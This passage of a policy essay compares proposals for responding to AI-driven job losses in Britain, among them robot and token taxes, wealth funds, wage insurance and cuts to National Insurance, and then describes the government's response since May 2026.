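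The nearest British equivalent is National Insurance. For a full-time worker on the National Living Wage, the employer's and employee's shares total £2.02 an hour, so the charge on Radclyffe's 75 hours of data entry would be £152. In 2017 Gates also counted income tax, which would bring the charge to £246, the same as the replacement tax. With either charge, software that costs £100 remains far cheaper than a clerk who costs £1,067. Gates's tax would therefore do more to raise revenue and treat the two equally than to "throttle" AI, as Radclyffe wishes. It would also need the same estimate of human hours.

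Gates would go further for some occupations by creating a category of "Human Reserved" jobs that only people could hold, either because the work is deeply personal or because the people doing it would struggle to find another job. Radclyffe's clerks in Cardiff might qualify for the second reason. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni accepts only the first. He argues in *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription* that reserving jobs because workers have nowhere else to go protects them for a while and makes the service more expensive.

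Etzioni sees a problem with reserving caring jobs too, which is that there may be nobody to do them. American home care aides earn a median of $34,900 a year, and official projections put openings in the occupation at about 765,000 a year. If only people may provide care and there are too few of them, the families who can pay most will get it. (Etzioni sits on the board of a company that makes an AI companion for old people, so he has an interest in the alternative.)

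### Taxing tokens

In August 2026 the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a left-of-centre think tank, published *Taxing times*, Ben Ansell's report on the British tax system. Ansell suggests taxing AI tokens so that the state captures some of the wealth that AI generates. He is mainly interested in revenue, and the tax would apply whether or not anyone had lost a job to AI.

The token tax is a small part of the report. Ansell expects population ageing to cause almost 80% of the extra pressure on public finances by 2075, and most of his nearer-term proposals concern property, capital gains and older people's incomes. For a future of great inequality or mass unemployment, he considers the token tax alongside two others. One is a progressive consumption tax, which would tax people on what they spend, with a tax-free allowance or a basic income to protect the poor. The other is a tax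 on "unearned rents", the exceptional profits that owners of AI might make if wealth became extremely concentrated. The think tank, IPPR, was cautious about the token tax and wrote of "exploring" an international version in its press release, *Nearly four-fifths of Britain’s rising fiscal costs will come from ageing*.

Ansell wants the tax to be international because he doubts that Britain could manage it alone. According to McElroy, the report warns that British service firms would pay a tax on their AI that foreign rivals would not. Most leading models also come from the United States and China, so Britain would have to ask foreign companies to accept continuous auditing for the benefit of the British Treasury.

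An American token tax would make this easier. Greg Casar, a Texas congressman who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed a bill to create one that same month, according to TaxProf Blog's *NY Times* post. A coalition without the United States might also work. Irwin and colleagues, who also favour a token tax, note that the European Union passed its data protection and AI laws despite American opposition.

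#### Why it is easier to collect

Governments can calculate a token tax from the bills that AI companies already send, but a minimum wage for robots requires an estimate of how many hours people would have needed to do the same work.

Irwin and colleagues would set the tax as a percentage of the bill. At 10%, a company that charged $1 for tokens would owe 10 cents. HMRC could collect the tax much as it collects VAT, without knowing how many tokens the customer used. It would need that number if the tax were a fixed amount per token, or if a subscription bundled AI with other software.

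Counting is harder. An AI company could under-report its tokens, substitute a cheaper model for the one it had declared, or hide the tokens that a model uses while reasoning. Irwin and colleagues propose three checks, each for use if the previous one fails:

1. The cloud company that runs the model compares the reported count with its own logs.
2. The authority charges a standard amount based on average use of that model, an idea borrowed from Norway's taxation of oil.
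3. Auditors inspect how the AI company generates and counts the tokens.

They rate token taxes as highly auditable but concede that the first two checks are still unsolved problems. For now an authority would need the third, and AI companies are likely to object to it on grounds of commercial secrecy. They also haven't solved the case of a firm that runs a freely available model on its own machines, though they suggest an international register of advanced chips. Etzioni regards that gap as decisive, because models already run on laptops and phones, and because a tax on American services would make Chinese models look cheaper.

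He overstates the problem when he says that nobody could collect the tax. Most small offices buy AI as a service, and a 10% surcharge would give them little reason to start running their own, though a high rate would give them a stronger one. A token tax is probably collectable if the rate is too low to slow adoption noticeably.

The same researchers also considered taxing the calculations a computer performs, which may be easier to audit. But if a developer halved the calculations needed to write 1,000 tokens, the tax would also halve, even though the AI would replace just as much work. A token tax has a milder form of this weakness, since a better model may finish the same job in fewer tokens.

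#### Why it misses the clerk

Etzioni compares taxing tokens to taxing keystrokes. A class learning calculus with an AI tutor uses tokens continuously, while a model that replaces a 40-person call centre might use relatively few.

Suppose AI costing £50,000 a year replaced 40 full-time workers on the National Living Wage. If none of them found other work, the state would lose about £255,500 a year in income tax and National Insurance. A 10% token tax would raise £5,000, about 2% of the loss. A group of schools that spent £50,000 on AI tutors would pay the same amount without having replaced anyone. Recovering the whole loss would require a rate of about 511%, which would also apply to the schools.

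The version that Irwin and colleagues propose would not apply to the call centre. It would tax only final consumption and exempt sales of AI between businesses, so as not to discourage investment. The reasoning resembles Diamond and Mirrlees's case for leaving machines untaxed, and it is sound if the aim is to raise money with little harm to growth. But the tax would exempt companies that replace their clerks with AI while charging the full rate to a teenager revising with a chatbot. British consumers already pay 20% VAT on an AI subscription, so the new tax would in effect raise VAT on chatbots. Ansell evidently has a wider tax in mind, since he worries about the competitiveness of British firms that use AI.

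Falling prices make the problem worse. According to figures Etzioni cites, the price of a given level of AI performance fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. A 10% tax would have fallen from $2 to less than a cent. A fixed tax of $2 per million tokens would have been almost 29 times the price by the end, and the schools would have paid it as well as the call centre.

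### Funds and dividends

Several proposals would give people a share of what AI's owners earn instead of taxing the use of AI. They would not slow adoption, and in a sense they depend on it, because they pay out more when AI is profitable.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, included two such ideas in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a 13-page paper published in April 2026. It suggests raising more from capital gains, corporate income and AI-driven returns, and "exploring new approaches such as taxes related to automated labor" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Headlines presented this as a call for robot taxes, but the wording commits OpenAI to very little, and the company describes all the ideas in the paper as "intentionally early and exploratory".

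OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes a Public Wealth Fund to give every citizen a share in growth from AI. The government would run the fund, and AI companies would provide some of the initial money. The fund would invest in those companies and in businesses that adopt AI, and pay the returns to citizens. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) compares it to Alaska's Permanent Fund, which pays state residents a yearly dividend from oil money.

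Such a fund would have to be very large to make a difference to a household. To pay £1,000 a year to each of about 55 million British adults from a 4% return, it would need roughly £1.4 trillion, nearly half of what Britain produces in a year. Alaska had oil under its own land and has fewer than a million people, whereas Britain would have to buy shares in AI companies that are mostly American, at prices that already reflect investors' high hopes.

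In the 2017 article in which he ridiculed robot taxes, Yanis Varoufakis proposed a "universal basic dividend", which would build up a fund without buying shares. Companies would give a fixed portion of their newly issued shares to a public trust, which would divide its income equally among all citizens. The scheme avoids his puzzle about Nexus the robot and the harvester, since the trust would own part of each company whatever machines the company used.

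The main weakness is that if Britain took a portion of every new share issue in London, an AI company could raise its money in New York instead. The trust would also start small and grow only as companies issued shares. A clerk who lost a job in its early years would receive very little, and no more than their former employer.

Higher taxes on capital gains, the profits from selling assets such as shares, would raise money sooner. Ansell wants to tax them at the same rates as income, with an allowance for investment. OpenAI suggests higher rates at the top. These taxes would reach British shareholders who profit from AI anywhere in the world, but usually not foreign shareholders who profit from replacing workers in Britain.

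### Paying employers and workers to adjust

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, agrees with Radclyffe that delay is useful. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that policy can provide more time "by slowing down job loss". But he would start with payments, and tax AI companies only if the loss of work turned out to be large and permanent. Those taxes, or a higher capital gains tax, could then fund a basic income.

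The timetable is clearer in the accompanying policy framework. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* sets out responses for the United States at three levels of disruption:

- At about 5% unemployment, the government would offer training grants, wage insurance and incentives for firms that keep and redeploy their workers.
- At 10%, it would expand unemployment insurance and might encourage firms to spread displacement over a longer period.
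- At unprecedented levels, it would need new sources of tax revenue and ways of sharing the money, such as a basic income.

On this scale, Britain's unemployment rate of 4.6% would put it close to the first level and far from the level that triggers a tax. But unemployment is a poor trigger for the problem Radclyffe describes, because a school-leaver who gives up looking for work does not count as unemployed. Anthropic says governments should also watch labour-force participation, wages and labour's share of national income.

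If an administrator on £20 an hour lost that job and found another at the National Living Wage, wage insurance that replaced half the difference would pay £3.65 an hour, or about £7,100 a year. Keeping the same person in the old job, when software could do the work for £1.33 an hour, would cost the employer about £41,500 a year. The insurance is much cheaper and leaves the firm free to use the software. But the administrator still bears half the loss, and someone who finds no new job gets nothing.

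Retention incentives are closer to Radclyffe's brake, since they reward employers for avoiding layoffs. Their main weakness is that most of the money goes to employers who were not planning layoffs. In 2020 the British government promised employers £1,000 for each furloughed worker they brought back and kept on. The head of HMRC asked ministers for a formal instruction to proceed because he could not be confident that the scheme offered value for money, and the government withdrew it before paying anything.

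The sums would also have to be far larger for AI. A firm that can save £25,000 a year by replacing a clerk will not keep the clerk in return for £1,000. An incentive to avoid layoffs would also not help with posts that firms never advertise.

Amodei would "readily accept the costs and market inefficiencies" of such policies because he expects gains from AI to outweigh them. He also has a stake in the order he proposes, in which the public pays for the early measures and taxes on AI companies come last, if at all. OpenAI has a similar stake in its own list. The Next Web described OpenAI's paper as partly a strategy to shape regulation, and put Anthropic in a similar position. However, Anthropic says it is willing to help fund the responses it recommends, and has committed $350 million to research and early-career fellowships.

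### Cutting the tax on employment

An employer compares the cost of a worker with the cost of the AI, so a government can influence the decision by making the worker cheaper or the AI more expensive. Abolishing the employer's National Insurance would take £1.52 an hour off the cost of a minimum-wage clerk, which would have the same effect on the decision as adding £1.52 an hour to the cost of the AI. Either change would protect the jobs that AI could do for between £12.71 and £14.23 an hour, including the cost of switching.

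The tax cut has practical advantages over the charge:

- HMRC already knows how many people a firm employs and what it pays them, so nobody has to define a robot.
- British workers also become cheaper compared with workers abroad, so firms have less reason to move work overseas.
- New posts benefit as well as existing ones. Progress gives the example of a marketing executive who wins a big client and can either hire someone or subscribe to an AI agent. An incentive against layoffs would not affect that choice, but a cut in National Insurance would.

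Economists are more enthusiastic about shifting taxes from labour to capital than about a robot tax. In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, cutting taxes on labour and raising them on capital increased employment about three and a half times as much as the best automation tax. Etzioni mainly recommends equalising the taxes on labour and capital, then spending the proceeds on retraining and on topping up the pay of workers who move to worse-paid jobs. He would also support Gates's tax on robots, but not the one on tokens.

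The drawback of abolishing employers' National Insurance is the expense. If an employer had 100 full-time clerks on the National Living Wage and the change stopped it from replacing five of them, the Treasury would lose about £297,000 a year, before counting the taxes those five would go on paying. That is £59,000 for each job saved, more than twice what a clerk earns. A tax on AI would instead raise money from the firms it failed to deter.

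Tax cuts can also reduce the cost of employing people only so far. To match the effect of a wage-sized tax, the state would have to bring the cost of a minimum-wage clerk down to £1.52 an hour, by giving up the employer's National Insurance and then paying £11.19 of the £12.71 wage itself. For software as cheap as Radclyffe's, a cut in employment taxes would remove an unfairness without saving many jobs.

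A narrower cut in employers' National Insurance might be better value. Employers already pay no National Insurance on most workers under 21. The government could extend that exemption to people in their early twenties, the age group in which American researchers found the clearest fall in employment. This would save employers up to £2,968 a year for each full-time worker on the National Living Wage. But firms would also save money on some young people they would have hired anyway, and a 26-year-old applying for the same job would be at a disadvantage.

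Britain moved in the opposite direction in April 2025, when it raised employers' National Insurance. Even Ansell's report, which argues for shifting taxes away from work, mentions reversing the last Conservative government's cuts to employees' National Insurance. The main rate was 12% in 2023 and is now 8%. Restoring the 12% rate would cost a full-time minimum-wage worker £489 a year, although it would not make that worker more expensive to employ.

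### How the alternatives compare

| Policy | Who proposed it | What the state taxes or pays | Slows adoption | Replaces revenue | Treats people and machines alike | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll tax on a "unit of labour" | Gates | Work, whoever or whatever does it | A little | Yes | Yes | Someone has to estimate the units |
| Token tax | Ansell, Gates and Casar | The use of AI models | Barely, at a low rate | Partly | No | It falls equally on a tutor and on software that replaces a clerk |
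| Jobs reserved for people | Gates | Nothing; the law bars machines | Yes, in those jobs | Only by keeping people in taxed work | No | Services cost more, and there may be too few workers |
| Public Wealth Fund | OpenAI | Citizens receive returns on shares | No | No | No | It needs vast sums before it pays much |
| Universal basic dividend | Varoufakis | Citizens receive income from newly issued shares | No | No | No | Companies can list abroad |
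| Higher tax on capital gains | Ansell, OpenAI and Amodei | Profits from selling assets | Hardly | Yes | Partly | It misses most foreign owners |
| Wage insurance | Amodei | Workers who take a lower-paid job | No | No, it costs money | No | It does not help people who find no job |
| Retention incentives | Amodei | Employers who avoid layoffs | A little | No, they cost money | Partly | They reward firms that planned no layoffs |
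| Lower employment taxes | Acemoglu and colleagues | Employers pay less tax on wages | A little | No, they cost money | Yes | Most of the money goes to jobs that are safe |

A government could combine some of these policies, using higher taxes on profits or capital gains to pay for wage insurance and a cut in National Insurance for young workers. This would serve Radclyffe's second and third aims better than his own charge, and HMRC already collects the taxes involved. No alternative serves his first aim well. Ministers who want to hold back software that costs pennies would need a very high charge or a ban.

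### What Britain has done since May 2026

The public was fairly receptive to a tax on AI when Radclyffe spoke. YouGov polled on the idea in the week of his BBC interview, describing it in a follow-up question as "a tax on work done by AI". According to YouGov's *How do Britons think AI will impact the UK*, 47% supported it and 20% opposed it. Support was between 55% and 58% among people who had voted Labour, Liberal Democrat or Green at the last election. Conservative voters backed it by 38% to 27%, and Reform UK voters by 34% to 31%.

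The description does not specify the rate, who would pay or how the money would be used, so respondents may have had different taxes in mind. In a follow-up interview, one man told YouGov that he wanted a levy on AI firms to fund a basic income. YouGov used an AI agent to carry out these interviews, so under a wage-sized tax it would have owed £12.71 for every hour that a human interviewer would have needed.

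King's College London had found slightly more support for a tax with a stated purpose. In its *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest*, 53% of the public backed a tax on companies to pay for retraining people affected by AI. The pollster Opinium surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over across the UK between 16 and 29 April, according to the college's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), so Radclyffe's publicity did not influence the result. A sense of unfairness may have. In the same research, 65% of the public expected the economic benefits of AI to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, although 55% of workers were not worried about AI replacing their own job. People who support a tax on companies may not have considered that companies could pass the cost on to them.

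The government's first response was to commission research. In June it launched the AI Economics Institute, chaired by the MIT economist Simon Johnson, to study how AI is changing the economy. The institute could measure displacement properly using records that only governments hold, which is the first item on Amodei's list.

Johnson shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Daron Acemoglu, whose work on the American tax code supports part of Radclyffe's argument. According to Irwin and colleagues, the two think new technology makes everyone better off only when it makes each worker more productive and workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. That view would justify trying to influence how employers use AI, but not necessarily by taxing it.

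By mid-July, Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister. This gave IPPR's ideas more weight, because the think tank is close to Burnham's leadership team, according to McElroy. None of the ideas is government policy, but they show what his allies have been discussing.

IPPR had already published other proposals on AI and work. One was a "worker support levy" to fund retraining and representation during disruption caused by AI, along with a legal duty on employers to consult staff and unions about the technology (Lewis Silkin, *Strike while the AI is hot*, 2026). In another report, IPPR called for taxes and subsidies that reward companies for making workers more productive "rather than simply automating roles", according to Public Sector Executive. These would target displacement more directly than a token tax does, but officials would have to decide which software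 helps workers and which replaces them, when the same product can do both in different offices.

Burnham's government presented its Budget on 28 October. The document says it "rejects broad-based tax rises" and protects most people and businesses from increases, at a time when the conflict in the Middle East has pushed up energy bills and the cost of government borrowing. HM Treasury absorbed part of that cost by accepting a smaller margin against the borrowing rules.

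A charge on every business that uses AI would be hard to reconcile with that promise, since about a third of firms with ten or more employees already use it. A tax on the profits of a few large AI companies would be easier to defend, because the same Budget raised the surcharge on banks' profits. Cutting employment taxes would be hard because removing employer's National Insurance for about five million full-time workers on the National Living Wage would use up the £15 billion margin in 2029–30, leaving nothing for the next shock. HM Treasury has left the larger decisions to a 10 Year Plan and the next spending review.
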